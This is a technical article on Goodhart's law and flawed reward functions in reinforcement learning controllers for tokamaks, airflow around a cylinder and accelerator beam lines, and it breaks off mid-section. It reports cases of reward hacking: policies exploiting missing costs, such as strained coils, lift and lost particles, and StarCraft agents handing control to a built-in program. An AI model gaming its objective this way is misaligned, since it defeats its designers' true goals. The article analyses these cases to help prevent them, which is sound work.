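# Goodhart's law and flawed reward functions in reinforcement learning for scientific control

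## Rewards, proxies and learned controllers

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, guided by a number called the reward. Physicists and engineers use it to build controllers for experimental machines, such as those that hold a fusion plasma in shape or steer a particle beam. The designer of such a controller has to turn the scientists' goal into a formula that a computer can evaluate thousands of times a second, and the formula never matches the goal exactly. The usual consequence is Goodhart's law, the observation from 1970s monetary economics that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once somebody optimises it.

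### The control loop

A tokamak is a ring-shaped vessel in which magnetic fields confine a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have broken up into charged particles. The Tokamak à Configuration Variable (TCV), at the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne, has 19 control coils whose currents determine the plasma's position and shape. Engineers conventionally precompute the coil currents for a given plasma and add a set of separate feedback controllers, which takes considerable effort whenever the target shape changes. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) replaced all of these controllers with one neural network.

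The network receives an observation 10,000 times a second. Each observation combines the targets for that moment with readings from 34 wire loops that sense magnetic flux, 38 probes that measure the local magnetic field and 19 coil-current sensors. The network returns an action, which is one voltage command per coil. The plasma moves, the sensors register the change, and the next step begins. An episode is one complete run of these steps. Most training episodes lasted one second, or 10,000 steps, but an episode ended early if the plasma crossed a forbidden limit. The policy is the learned rule that turns observations into actions, and on TCV it had to produce each action within 50 microseconds.

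During training a further number enters at every step, the reward. Degrave and colleagues scored each objective (plasma current, position, points along the boundary) between 0 and 1 by its distance from the target, merged the scores into one, and scaled the result so that a flawless second earned 100, or 0.01 per step. Crossing a forbidden limit cost a large penalty. The learning algorithm looks beyond the reward of a single step, because a voltage that helps now may ruin the plasma a moment later. What it maximises, on average over many episodes, is the return:

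$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{T-t-1} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the length of the episode, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. Anzalone (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics*, gives a rule of thumb that a policy's effective horizon is about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, beyond which a reward has less than 37% of the weight of an immediate one. The TCV controller used $\gamma = 0.99$, so its horizon was 100 steps, or ten milliseconds. A reward a tenth of a second away had less than a ten-thousandth of the weight of an immediate one.

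Degrave and colleagues used the reward only during training. They then froze the network and ran it on the real machine, where in a basic test it kept the plasma boundary within about 0.75 cm of its target on average. The frozen network controls the machine with whatever behaviour the reward formula favoured during training.

### Where such controllers run

Scientific control means keeping a physical system, such as a plasma, a beam, an air flow, a suspended mirror or a qubit, in a desired state or moving it along a planned path. By late 2026 researchers had applied reinforcement learning to all five of these systems, though unevenly.

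Learned controllers have been demonstrated on more machines in fusion than in other fields. Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, list demonstrations of magnetic control on TCV, on DIII-D in the United States, and on EAST, HL-3 and EXL-50U in China. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (2026) describes a policy that matched the machine's conventional controller in simulation with less control effort from the stabilising coil. The team then ran the policy on the tokamak. Some demonstrations provide only limited evidence. Sonker, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics-Informed Adaptive Offline RL for Real-Time Tokamak Plasma Control*, had two discharges on DIII-D to test their policy, and its typical error was about a fifth of the target for plasma rotation and about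 half for electron temperature.

Accelerator physicists have steered real beams with learned policies at CERN, at DESY in Hamburg and elsewhere. At DESY's ARES machine, according to Anzalone, two experienced operators got slightly closer to the target beam than the policy but took about ten times as long. *Improving cosmological reach of a gravitational wave observatory using Deep Loop Shaping* (2025) presents a policy for the LIGO gravitational-wave detectors, whose mirrors must hang almost perfectly still. The policy was trained in a model fitted to measurements of the instrument. *Reinforcement Learning Control of Quantum Error Correction* (2025) describes a learned controller for a quantum processor with over a thousand adjustable parameters. The controller made the error rate 2.4 times more stable against deliberately added drift. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Separation Control in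 Turbulent Wind-Tunnel Flow* (Avdiiv, Weiner and Steinfurth, 2026) describes a policy used to keep air moving forward along a widening duct, where it tends to break away from the wall. The forward-flow fraction reached about 53%, compared with 40% for conventional periodic forcing and 51% for an optimised version of that forcing.

That last policy learned on the real flow in real time, which is unusual. Trial and error can take millions of steps, and an untrained policy acts more or less at random. On an accelerator this would use up scarce beam time, and a lost beam can damage components. Sonker and colleagues call learning on a live tokamak impractical because of both safety and cost. Training therefore usually happens in a simulator. Degrave and colleagues ran 5,000 copies of theirs in parallel for one to three days. Where physics codes are too slow or unreliable, a model learned from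 old data can replace them. Sonker and colleagues fitted theirs to about 16,000 past DIII-D discharges of four to five seconds each, or some twenty hours of plasma gathered over more than a decade. Learning on the machine makes sense when trials are cheap and few are needed. Anzalone recounts that a policy for eleven controls at CERN's AWAKE experiment learned to correct the beam's path in about 350 iterations, which took half an hour of beam time.

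A simulator also lets designers base the reward on quantities that no sensor supplies in time. It computes the plasma's exact outline at every step, whereas on TCV the analysts had to reconstruct the outline from magnetic readings after the discharge.

### True objective and proxy reward

The true objective is what the scientists want from a controller, whether or not anyone has written it down. For TCV, it would be roughly to hold the plasma in the requested shape long enough to study it, on the real machine, without losing the plasma or straining the coils. The reward that the computer evaluates is a proxy for this objective. *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents* (2026) similarly describes rewards in active flow control as "low-dimensional proxies of engineering objectives" such as drag, lift or heat transfer.

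Not every difference between the two matters. Doubling every reward and penalty leaves all policies in the same order. Reward misspecification is a difference that changes which policies score best, and it is a property of the formula, present before any training starts. Reward hacking is something a policy does: it gains proxy reward in a way that fails or harms the true objective. Anzalone gives the example of a policy that tunes a beam for transmission, the share of particles that arrive, and disregards emittance, a measure of how spread out the beam is in position and angle. More particles reach the end, in a beam that may be useless to the experiment. Nothing about this requires intent, and a weak learning algorithm may never find the flaw that a stronger one exploits. (Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned the idea into a formal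 relation between two reward functions.)

Degrave and colleagues advise specifying as little as possible in the reward, so that the algorithm has room to find good solutions. One of their own results supports this. When they asked only for a given plasma position and current, the policy produced a rounder plasma, which removes the vertical instability that makes elongated plasmas hard to control. That was a sensible solution to the task they had set. But elongated plasmas retain heat better, so if a team had wanted one and forgotten to include it in the reward, the same behaviour would have scored very well despite being a failure.

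### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Charles Goodhart was an adviser at the Bank of England. In *Whither Now?* (1997), he recalls that the Bank asked him around 1970 to find out whether incomes and interest rates predict how much money people hold. They seemed to, and the Bank used the result to argue for dropping direct limits on lending, since interest rates alone should then be enough to control the money supply. Within a couple of years the relation had broken down for broad money, the Bank's preferred indicator, but it held for a narrower measure. Goodhart saw that in most developed countries the relation that failed worst was almost always the one for the indicator the central bank had chosen. He made a joke of this in a footnote for a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia. In the wording that stuck, such a regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon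 it for control purposes". The popular version came from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

Goodhart's own explanation depends on how people respond to incentives. Banks that were free to compete bid so hard for deposits that some customers could arguably profit by borrowing money and depositing it again, which raised the indicator without matching growth in incomes. A plasma does not respond to incentives, so it is unclear from this explanation whether the law applies to plasma control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, give the most useful answer because they separate four mechanisms that the law's usual wording does not distinguish. In their set-up, someone cares about a goal $G$ but can observe only a measure $M$, and favours states in which $M$ is high.

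In the regressional variant $M$ is simply $G$ plus noise. Selecting for high $M$ then also selects for lucky noise. If goal and noise are independent and normally distributed around zero, a state that measures $m$ has an expected true value of

$$E[G \mid M=m] = m\,\frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_G^2+\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}$$

so with equal variances half of the apparent advantage is an illusion. An operator who tries a hundred magnet settings and keeps the one with the best single transmission reading will see this the next morning. The result disappoints but does no harm, since in this simple model a higher $M$ still means a higher $G$ on average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) rates the regressional variant the easiest to beat, because Bayesian reasoning can correct for it.

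Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate. Optimisation pushes the system outside the range in which anyone had observed the link between $M$ and $G$, and the link may fail abruptly there. The measure may rest on an approximation that was accurate enough under ordinary conditions, or the system may behave differently past some boundary. For example, an extreme plasma shape may score highly in a simulator fitted to ordinary plasmas even though the real machine cannot hold it.

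In the causal variant, the regulator's own intervention breaks the link between the measure and the goal. For example, an air jet that blows straight onto a wall sensor would raise the measured forward flow but leave the rest of the flow as separated as before. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this can happen even to someone who understands the system perfectly.

Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with its own goals, and the British banks of 1972 are the closest example. An example in scientific control would be two groups sharing an accelerator, one of which tunes for logged beam intensity because it knows the log is used to assign the next shift.

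Only the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law requires an opponent. The regressional and extremal variants follow from selection alone, and the causal variant follows from acting on the system. Training selects a policy and running that policy acts on the system, so all three can affect a learned controller in a laboratory where everybody wants the same thing. Describing the policy as the other agent, with the reward as its incentive, adds little for a controller with no aims beyond its reward, because the flaw to repair is the same. Manheim and Garrabrant classify cases with such an agent as the cobra effect, named after a supposed colonial bounty on dead cobras that led people to breed them.

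Collapse is not certain either. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the outcome of pushing a measure too far depends on how the gap between measure and goal is distributed, above all on how likely very large gaps are. The result can be merely useless for the goal or actively harmful to it, and harm is more likely when the distribution has a long tail.

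### Failures with other causes

Even with a good reward, a controller can fail because it never learns the task. Adishchev and colleagues trained a policy in simulation to start up a plasma in EAST. The plasma begins against the inner wall and must then detach into a "diverted" state, in which the magnetic field guides the exhaust away. Reaching that state takes a few hundred steps of careful control, and a policy that never attempts it still collects a substantial reward for keeping the plasma steady against the wall. To encourage the switch, the team added a bonus for the diverted state as large as the best possible score on everything else. The resulting policy reached the diverted state in 86% of 1,024 test scenarios and held it to the end in 58%. Most failures came at the highest currents, which the team believes may be unreachable without extra heating, in which case changing the reward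 would not help.

The proxy return distinguishes this case from reward hacking. A policy stuck against the wall scores lower than one that makes the switch, so the formula ranks the two correctly, but training has failed to find the better policy. A policy that hacks the reward scores at least as well as one that does the task as intended. More training may help the stuck policy but is likely to make the hacking worse.

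Hardware faults can also make an otherwise good policy perform badly. In one of the two DIII-D discharges, the sensors showed a large spike in plasma rotation just as the policy took over, which Sonker and colleagues attribute mostly to diagnostic error. The policy responded reasonably to the false reading by cutting some of the beam power that spins the plasma, but it overshot. They add that sensor and actuator dropouts are common in real operation and that their training did not yet include them.

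The separation is less clear when a policy's own commands cause the fault. On TCV, a power supply can stick at zero output if a coil current changes sign while the controller requests too little voltage. Degrave and colleagues dealt with this by penalizing currents near zero in the reward.

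## Listing the costs a reward leaves out

The TCV team could penalise currents near zero because somebody knew that the power supplies stick there. When nobody mentions a cost, the reward has no term for it, so the learning algorithm ignores it. There seems to be no systematic count of reward flaws in scientific control, but a missing cost is the flaw that recurs in the cases that teams have described in detail. Often the cost is so familiar to the people who run the machine that they didn't think to mention it.

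### Coils meant for another purpose

Martin Riedmiller, a DeepMind team lead who worked on the TCV project, described one such case from it in a 2023 interview on TalkRL, a reinforcement learning podcast. The account relies on his memory alone. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes him in a collection of 26 cases in which learning and search algorithms surprised their developers.

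Riedmiller recalls that the first learned controller to work on the real machine kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which the physicists in Lausanne had doubted a neural network could do. It used coils meant for a different purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the system. The physicists were surprised that the strategy worked at all, but asked the team not to use it again because they feared something would eventually break. Riedmiller does not say which coils the controller used or how large the strain was, and he mentions no damage.

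The two accounts of the repair differ. Dharna and colleagues write that the team removed the coils from the action space (the set of commands open to the policy) and then retrained. Riedmiller says only that the team added a constraint not to use the coils "in that way", and that training then produced a different policy. The difference matters to anyone copying the remedy, because banning a coil is much stronger than restricting its use. The controllers that Degrave and colleagues published command all 19 coils, which fits a restriction better than a permanent ban, though the team may have changed the set-up several times in between.

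Riedmiller attributes the mishap to the controller's designers not knowing that the coils were unsuitable. Plasma engineers did know, but their knowledge was built into the structure of the old control system. Workshop slides by Duval, Fasoli and colleagues (2023) list the traditional steps of tokamak control, and the first is to choose which combinations of coils will control each quantity. An engineer who never connects a coil to the stabilising loop protects it without having to write a rule about strain. The learned controller replaced this structure with a single network that could command every coil, which removed the protection. Training in simulation could not have restored it, because the simulator in the published work treats the coils as electrical circuits and does not compute strain.

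### Drag, lift and two small jets

The second well-documented case is a simulation, which makes it easier to analyze. A cylinder in a steady stream sheds vortices from alternating sides, which shake the cylinder and increase its drag. Rabault, Kuchta and colleagues (2018), in *Artificial Neural Networks Trained Through Deep Reinforcement Learning Discover Control Strategies*, placed two small jets on the sides of such a cylinder and trained a policy to control them. The policy's input was the flow velocity at 151 points. The Reynolds number, the ratio of inertial to viscous forces in a flow, was 100, low enough for the wake to be regular.

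The team wanted to reduce drag on a cylinder, so the obvious reward was the negative of the drag coefficient. With that reward, the policy cut drag by up to about 18%, more than twice the roughly 8% that the team eventually reported as its result. An appendix to Rabault and Kuhnle (2019), *Accelerating Deep Reinforcement Learning Strategies of Flow Control Through a Multi-Environment Approach*, describes the unwanted strategy behind the larger figure. After a certain point, the jets run steadily at full strength in one direction, with one side blowing while the other sucks. This makes the wake lopsided and puts a large sideways force, or lift, on the cylinder, which would be harmful in most practical uses.

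Rabault and colleagues therefore added a lift penalty:

$$r_t = -\langle C_D\rangle_T - 0.2\,\bigl|\langle C_L\rangle_T\bigr|$$

$C_D$ and $C_L$ are the drag and lift coefficients, and the angle brackets denote an average over the last vortex-shedding cycle. With this reward, the policy used the jets to calm the wake. Once the flow had settled, the jets needed a flow rate of only about 0.5% of the flow rate meeting the cylinder.

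A little arithmetic shows how much protection the weight of 0.2 gives. Uncontrolled drag was about 3.2, so the step from an 8% cut to an 18% cut is worth roughly 0.32 in reward. Steady blowing stops paying when the penalty exceeds that gain:

$$0.2\,|C_L| > 0.32 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad |C_L| > 1.6$$

This figure is rough, because 18% is the top of the range the team saw. But it shows that a policy can still gain reward while producing lift, despite the penalty, if it reduces drag enough. Rabault and Kuhnle's version of the formula gives lift the same weight as drag, which lowers the break-even point to about 0.32.

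A penalty on lift averaged over a full cycle is zero if the lift swings evenly from side to side, however violent the swings. Jia and Xu (2026), in *Toward Fully Stabilized Flow Control Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies for a similar cylinder at Reynolds numbers from 100 to 400, with the jets in five different positions. At 300, with the jets 75° round from the rear of the cylinder, one policy had an average lift of 0.00 with a standard deviation of 0.94, so a penalty on cycle-averaged lift would have been close to zero. That policy also reduced drag by 31%, the most of the five positions.

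Jia and Xu's baseline reward has the same ingredients as the earlier ones:

$$r = C_{D,0} - C_D - \omega\,|C_L|$$

Here $C_{D,0}$ is the drag without control, a constant that leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. The paper does not state the weight $\omega$. There is no term for how much the forces fluctuate and none for the effort of the jets. At a Reynolds number of 400, with the jets at 105°, Jia and Xu compared four ways of training:

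| Set-up | Reward | What the policy observes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Baseline | Current readings only | Unsteady lift and drag, rapidly fluctuating jets |
| A2 | Baseline, with other learning settings | Current readings only | Much less drag, jets at their limit, lift at its maximum |
| A3 | Redesigned | Current readings only | Unsteady lift and drag, rapidly fluctuating jets |
| A4 | Redesigned | Recent history of readings | Steady flow, low drag and low lift |

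A2's outcome is striking because A1 had the same reward and did not reach it. The reward curve in A2 converged smoothly, so a team watching only that curve would have seen no problem. Jia and Xu changed three settings together between A1 and A2: how much random exploration is encouraged, how far the policy may move in an update, and how much data each update uses. They do not show that the combination optimised any harder, so the comparison cannot establish that a stronger optimiser found a flaw that a weaker one missed. A similar change at a Reynolds number of 200 steadied the training curve but left the behaviour much the same.

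A2 may not have been reward hacking, because its reward included a penalty for lift and the extreme strategy may have scored worse than steady control. That strategy may well have scored best if $\omega$ was small, but if $\omega$ was large, training may have got stuck at the edge of the permitted range. Jia and Xu call it a "shortcut" and blame the design of the reward, which is plausible given the earlier cylinder results. In either case, one reward led to two very different behaviours under different learning settings, so a single well-behaved training run is weak evidence that a reward is sound.

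The redesigned reward averages drag and lift over time and adds a charge for their variability:

$$r = r_{\text{base}} - \bar C_D - \omega_1\,|\bar C_L| - \omega_2\,(\sigma_{C_D} + \sigma_{C_L})$$

where $r_{\text{base}}$ is again the uncontrolled drag, a bar marks a sliding average and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation over a shedding period. This closes the gap left by averaging, yet A3 still failed. A4 differed from A3 only in giving the policy a history of sensor readings, and that was enough to steady the flow. So writing the cost down was necessary here but not sufficient, since a policy that sees one instant at a time has trouble telling which way the wake is moving. With the new reward and the history together, the best policies cut drag by 28% at a Reynolds number of 300 and by 34% at 400. Both figures are three points below the best that the oscillating policies had reached, which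 is a fair measure of how much of the earlier "improvement" came from ignoring the shaking.

The redesigned reward still omits jet effort. Most of the new policies used little jet flow anyway, because a calm wake needs little correction. But with the jets at 60°, the policy kept running them after the oscillation had stopped, because the reward included no penalty for doing so.

### Misweighting, ontology and scope

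*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) divides flawed rewards into three kinds and illustrates them with road traffic. In misweighting, the proxy includes the right considerations but gives them the wrong relative importance, for instance by penalizing hard acceleration, and therefore carbon emissions, too lightly. In ontological misspecification, the proxy uses the wrong quantity to capture a concept. For example, a city that wants short commutes might reward high average speed, which is a similar goal, but average speed can rise without commutes getting shorter. In scope misspecification, the proxy measures the right thing over too small a domain, as when a city monitors speeds only on highways and pushes congestion into side streets.

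Pan and colleagues classify a missing cost as an ontological flaw, although it could also count as misweighting with a weight of zero. One of their examples is a reward for managing an epidemic that ignores the political cost of restrictions. By that convention, the omission of coil strain at TCV is ontological, and so is the omission of lift from the cylinder reward. The averaged lift penalty is also ontological, since it uses mean lift to stand for sideways loading in general. A2 seems to have a misweighting flaw for lift, if the weight was indeed too low, and an ontological flaw for jet effort.

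Dharna and colleagues retell a hardware example from 2002 that illustrates the problem of scope. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary search, which is not reinforcement learning but also maximises a score, to configure a circuit as a 25 kHz oscillator. The score rewarded a signal that looked steady over a sampling window of two milliseconds. One circuit scored almost perfectly without oscillating properly. It acted as a radio receiver, amplifying nearby computers' signals, which happened to be stable for two milliseconds. A coil that weakens slightly with every discharge would pose the same problem for a reward that covers a single second of plasma.

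The labels are useful mainly because each kind of error needs a different check. A designer can look for misweighting with a break-even calculation like the one above, and for scope errors by comparing what the reward measures with what the policy can affect. To find a missing cost, the designer has to examine the machine systematically, because the cost doesn't appear in the formula.

### How to look for missing costs

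The actuators are a good place to start. For each one, the designer writes down what it is for and who would have to repair it, then imagines the policy holding it at its limit for an entire episode, and then flipping it between extremes at every step. An optimiser has no reason to avoid either behaviour unless something in the reward or the set-up discourages it. On the cylinder, the first happened under the drag-only reward and something close to the second happened in A1. Actuators also need to be checked in combination. The force on a magnet coil depends on its own current and on the field from the coils around it, so two currents that are each within limits may strain the structure together.

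The list should include anything besides the policy that acts on the machine. Dharna and colleagues describe policies trained to fight small battles in the computer game StarCraft II. Their scores rose, but the researchers found that the policies had learned to run out of the zone in which they had control. Outside it, the game's own fairly competent program took over the fighting. Many laboratory machines have a conventional controller that steps in when something goes wrong. If the reward keeps accumulating while this backup is in charge, a policy may score well by handing over control early.

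One way to find the quantities a reward does not measure is to ask the machine's owners what they would complain about after a bad run, then cross out everything the reward already computes, except quantities it includes only as averages. The next step is to check whether the policy's actions can change each remaining item. Items that the simulator does not compute deserve the most attention, because simulated training and testing cannot show them getting worse.

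Operators' habits are the hardest to collect because people seldom state a rule that nobody breaks. Asking operators "What would you never do with this machine?" works better than asking "What are the constraints?" Old logs also help. If a simulated policy uses a combination of coil currents that appears in none of several thousand past discharges, somebody should ask why. A rough first policy is also worth training just to show operators how it behaves. The physicists in Lausanne identified the strain after the controller had run on their tokamak. A simulated run would probably have shown them the same coil currents at no risk.

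Applied to the cylinder of Rabault and colleagues, the exercise gives a list like this:

| Possible cost or loophole | Treatment in the original set-up |
|---|---|
| Jets work as thrusters | Ruled out: they point straight out from the sides, and their flows sum to zero |
| Very strong jets | Capped during training at 6% of the flow that meets the cylinder |
| Sudden jumps in jet flow | Smoothed between one command and the next |
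| Steady sideways force | Penalised, with a weight of 0.2 |
| Oscillating sideways force | No term of its own |
| Energy to run the jets | No term, though the cap bounds it |

The team considered more than the reward formula shows. They addressed four of the six items in some way, but used a penalty for only one.

### Choosing a remedy

Removing an actuator is the bluntest remedy and the most dependable. It requires no weight and no estimate of how much harm the actuator does, and the ban holds on the real machine as well as in the simulator. It makes sense when the task does not need the actuator. In an experiment with two separate plasmas in the vessel at once, Degrave and colleagues disabled one fast coil because they judged its fields unnecessary for those plasmas. Removing an actuator reduces what the controller can do, and the designer should recheck the remaining actuators afterwards,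 since the retrained policy may rely on them more. A subtler version removes only certain combinations of commands. Rabault and colleagues kept both jets but forced them to cancel, which ruled out thrust.

If an actuator is needed but only safe within a known range, a hard limit on the command is usually best, because the control software can enforce it whatever the policy outputs. But a limit does not reduce the reward for a bad strategy. With no lift penalty, the cylinder policy went to the maximum and stayed there, so the limit determined how large the harmful lift became. A designer should therefore choose a limit that the machine could tolerate for a whole run. Limiting the rate of change protects against damage from sudden jumps. In the cylinder simulation, each numerical step moved the jet flow a tenth of the remaining distance to the commanded value. This prevented jumps, but each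 command lasted 50 steps, so the jets could still reach full strength.

Many limits apply to the results of commands rather than the commands themselves, so software cannot enforce them simply by clipping. Degrave and colleagues set limits on coil current and on the edge safety factor, a measure of how the magnetic field twists near the plasma's edge. They taught the policies to stay within these limits by ending training episodes early and applying large penalties. On the tokamak itself, staying within the limits is only learned behaviour, so it does not replace the machine's own protection systems.

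Ending the episode also interacts with the sign of the other rewards. The TCV rewards were positive, so an early end meant losing future income. On the cylinder the reward is always negative, around −3 for each of 80 actions, and a policy that could end the episode at the start would escape a total of about −240. The penalty for breaking a limit would have to be larger than that, or the policy would do well to break the limit at once. (Discounting makes the figure smaller but leaves the problem.)

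In the StarCraft case, the researchers changed the set-up, altering the boundary so that the built-in program could no longer take over. Dharna and colleagues note that they could have changed the reward instead by penalising the handover, in which case any remaining trick would have been a flaw in the reward. Changing the set-up, where possible, is generally safer because there is no penalty weight to get wrong.

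A penalty term suits drawbacks that vary in degree and that the scientists are willing to trade for better performance. A little lift is acceptable if it allows a large reduction in drag, and some jet effort is unavoidable. The designer must be able to compute the drawback during training and must set the weight above the break-even value for every bad strategy they can think of. That value changes with conditions, so a weight that works at a Reynolds number of 100 may be too small at 400, where there is far more drag to remove. A penalty is a poor choice for damage that must never happen, because a large enough gain elsewhere can always outweigh the penalty.

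Constrained optimisation is useful when the scientists can name an acceptable level for a cost but have no idea what weight would achieve it. The problem becomes

$$\max_\pi\; J_r(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

where $J_r$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$, $J_c$ is its expected cost, and $d$ is the limit. The usual method introduces a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ and trains the policy to maximise

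$$J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_c(\pi) - d\bigr)$$

while adjusting the multiplier at intervals:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\bigr)$$

with a small step size $\eta$. If the cost is above the limit, $\lambda$ grows and the cost becomes more expensive. If the cost is below the limit, $\lambda$ shrinks. In effect this is a penalty whose weight adjusts itself during training. For the cylinder, a team could ask for an average absolute lift below 0.1 and would not have to guess between weights of 0.2 and 1.

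With this method, the policy will break the constraint during training while $\lambda$ is still adjusting, which is acceptable in a simulator but may not be on hardware. The alternating updates to the policy and $\lambda$ can also make both the cost and $\lambda$ oscillate. The constraint holds only on average, so a few discharges can put very high stress on the coils even when the average stress is within the limit. If each discharge matters, the designer can define the cost as the peak stress or as the chance of exceeding a threshold, or go back to a hard limit. The method also cannot limit a cost that the designer has not listed.

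These remedies work well together. A coil that the task needs can reasonably have a hard limit at the highest level it can survive, and a penalty or constraint below that limit to keep ordinary use modest.

### Unexpected strategies that are worth keeping

It would be a mistake for a designer who has listed these costs to also forbid everything unfamiliar. The TCV coil strategy was unacceptable because of the strain it caused, not because it was surprising, and according to Riedmiller it led to a physical insight that the Lausanne team had not had before.

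Dharna and colleagues include a case where the surprise was welcome. In 2014 the physicist Mario Krenn wrote a search program that assembled virtual optics experiments from standard laboratory parts, looking for complex forms of entanglement between photons. He allowed it two photon-pair sources with three correlated states each, and assumed that nothing could exceed $3 \times 3 = 9$ dimensions of entanglement. A week later it had found a state with ten. This could easily have been a bug in the simulator, but after several days of discussion Krenn and his supervisor, Anton Zeilinger, worked out that the program had rediscovered a technique from an experiment of the early 1990s, which nobody had connected with this sort of entanglement. The physicists could then extend the idea by hand, and other groups have since confirmed some of the resulting predictions in the laboratory. The program's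 result contradicted one of Krenn's assumptions, but it met his actual goal and did no harm.

A strange strategy should therefore be judged by what harm it does, and to whom. If nobody who knows the machine can name a harm, and the quantities outside the reward look normal, the strategy deserves a further test. Operators' habits need the same scrutiny, because some protect equipment and others only make a conventional controller easier to design. For example, existing tokamak controllers typically keep the coils that drive the plasma current strictly separate from those that shape the plasma. Degrave and colleagues found that their policies used a varying mixture of both to sustain the current, and they reported this as a promising capability. A team that had restricted the action space to match every habit would have ruled it out in advance.

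## Combining several requirements into one reward

A reward must combine all the requirements into a single number, and the formula determines how much of one requirement a policy can give up to gain on another. The cylinder reward, with its drag term and weighted lift penalty, was a weighted sum. This is the most familiar formula, but it is often a poor choice when several requirements must all hold at once.

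### Sum, product and soft minimum

Suppose a team wants a particle beam to have a certain position and width and to lose few particles along the way, and scores each requirement from 0 to 1. Controller A gets 0.9 for matching the target position and width and 0.9 for transmission. Few physicists would prefer Controller B, which matches the target perfectly but delivers only a fifth of the particles.

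If the team cares mostly about the match, it might give the two scores weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and add them. It could also multiply the scores. A third option is a soft minimum, an average in which low scores count for more:

$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,x_i\,e^{\alpha x_i}}{\sum_i w_i\,e^{\alpha x_i}}, \qquad \alpha < 0$$

Here $x_i$ are the scores, $w_i$ are optional weights, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the worst score dominates. At $\alpha = 0$ the formula is an ordinary weighted average, and as $\alpha$ becomes very negative it approaches the lowest score. With $\alpha = -5$ and equal weights, the three rules give:

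| Controller | Match | Transmission | Weighted sum | Product | Soft minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.20 | 0.21 |

Only the sum ranks B first. Suppose a policy that starts out like A achieves a perfect match by losing particles. Under the sum, it could lose nearly all of them and still score as high as A. Under the product, it would score lower than A once transmission fell below 0.81, and under the soft minimum the threshold is about 0.85.

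Better weights would fix this case. B wins only if the match has a weight above 0.875, and with equal weights A wins by 0.90 to 0.60. But some compromises can't win under any weights. If the machine allows only B, a controller C with the opposite scores (match 0.2, transmission 1.0), and a controller D that gets 0.55 on both, then with equal weights B and C each get 0.60 and D gets 0.55. Changing the weights raises either B or C and leaves D at 0.55. The product ranks D first, with 0.30 against 0.20 for B and C, and so does the soft minimum.

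Multiplying the scores also has drawbacks. Ten requirements that each score 0.9 multiply to 0.35, so a long list makes a good policy look mediocre. Multiplying a factor by a positive constant leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, so a designer who wants to emphasise one requirement has to raise its score to a power. When one factor is close to zero, progress on the others barely changes the reward, so the learning algorithm gets little signal for improving them.

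The soft minimum has a less obvious flaw, which shows up in its derivative:

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i} = s_i\,\bigl[1 + \alpha\,(x_i - S)\bigr]$$

where $s_i$ is the share of the total weight that falls on score $i$. With $\alpha = -5$, the bracket turns negative once a score exceeds the merged value by more than 0.2. Improving that score then lowers the reward. For example, if B's match got worse, from 1.0 to 0.6, its soft minimum would rise from 0.21 to 0.25. The effect is small and disappears when the scores are close together, but early in training they often aren't. A related formula, $\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\bigl(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i e^{\alpha x_i}\bigr)$ for $n$ scores, also favours the worst score and always rises when any score improves.

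A sum is still the right choice for quantities that the scientists would trade against each other at a fixed rate, such as pumping power and drag. When every requirement is indispensable, a product or soft minimum is safer. Whatever the formula, a designer can invent a few pairs like A and B, ask the machine's operators which of each pair they prefer, and check that the reward ranks them the same way. This check takes an afternoon and needs no training run.

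### Matching the beam by losing it

A case similar to controller B occurred at the Cooler Synchrotron (COSY), a storage ring for protons and deuterons at Forschungszentrum Jülich in Germany. A 94-metre beam line carries ions from a smaller accelerator to the ring. Operators normally adjust its magnets by hand to get as much beam into the ring as possible, which is slow and gives inconsistent beams. In *Injection Optimization at Particle Accelerators via Reinforcement Learning*, Awal, Hetzel and colleagues (2024) trained a policy to set the eleven magnets of the last section, seven of which steer the beam and four of which focus it. A camera records the beam spot on a fluorescent screen at the end of the line, and the operators specify the spot's target position and width, both horizontally and vertically.

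The first reward measured only the mismatch between the spot and those four target numbers. Early policies matched the target while losing some or most of the beam. This was possible because the centre and width of a spot are averages over the particles that arrive, however few. Losing particles may even have helped, since the spot is narrower when the beam pipe absorbs the outermost particles. Anzalone gives an example of the reverse mistake, a policy that maximises transmission and ignores beam quality.

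The repaired reward multiplies the two requirements:

$$\text{precision}_t = (1 - \text{mismatch}_t) \times \text{transmission}_t$$

Mismatch is the total error in position and width, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. To calculate transmission, the simulator tracks 1,000 particles and gives each one the average of two numbers. The first is the fraction of the line it covered, and the second is 1 if it reached the end and 0 if it didn't. A particle that hits the wall nine tenths of the way along scores 0.45, and one that reaches the end scores 1. An untrained policy that loses the whole beam therefore scores higher if it loses it later, and the jump from just under 0.5 to 1 still strongly rewards getting particles to the end.

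The full reward subtracts a penalty for unhelpful adjustments:

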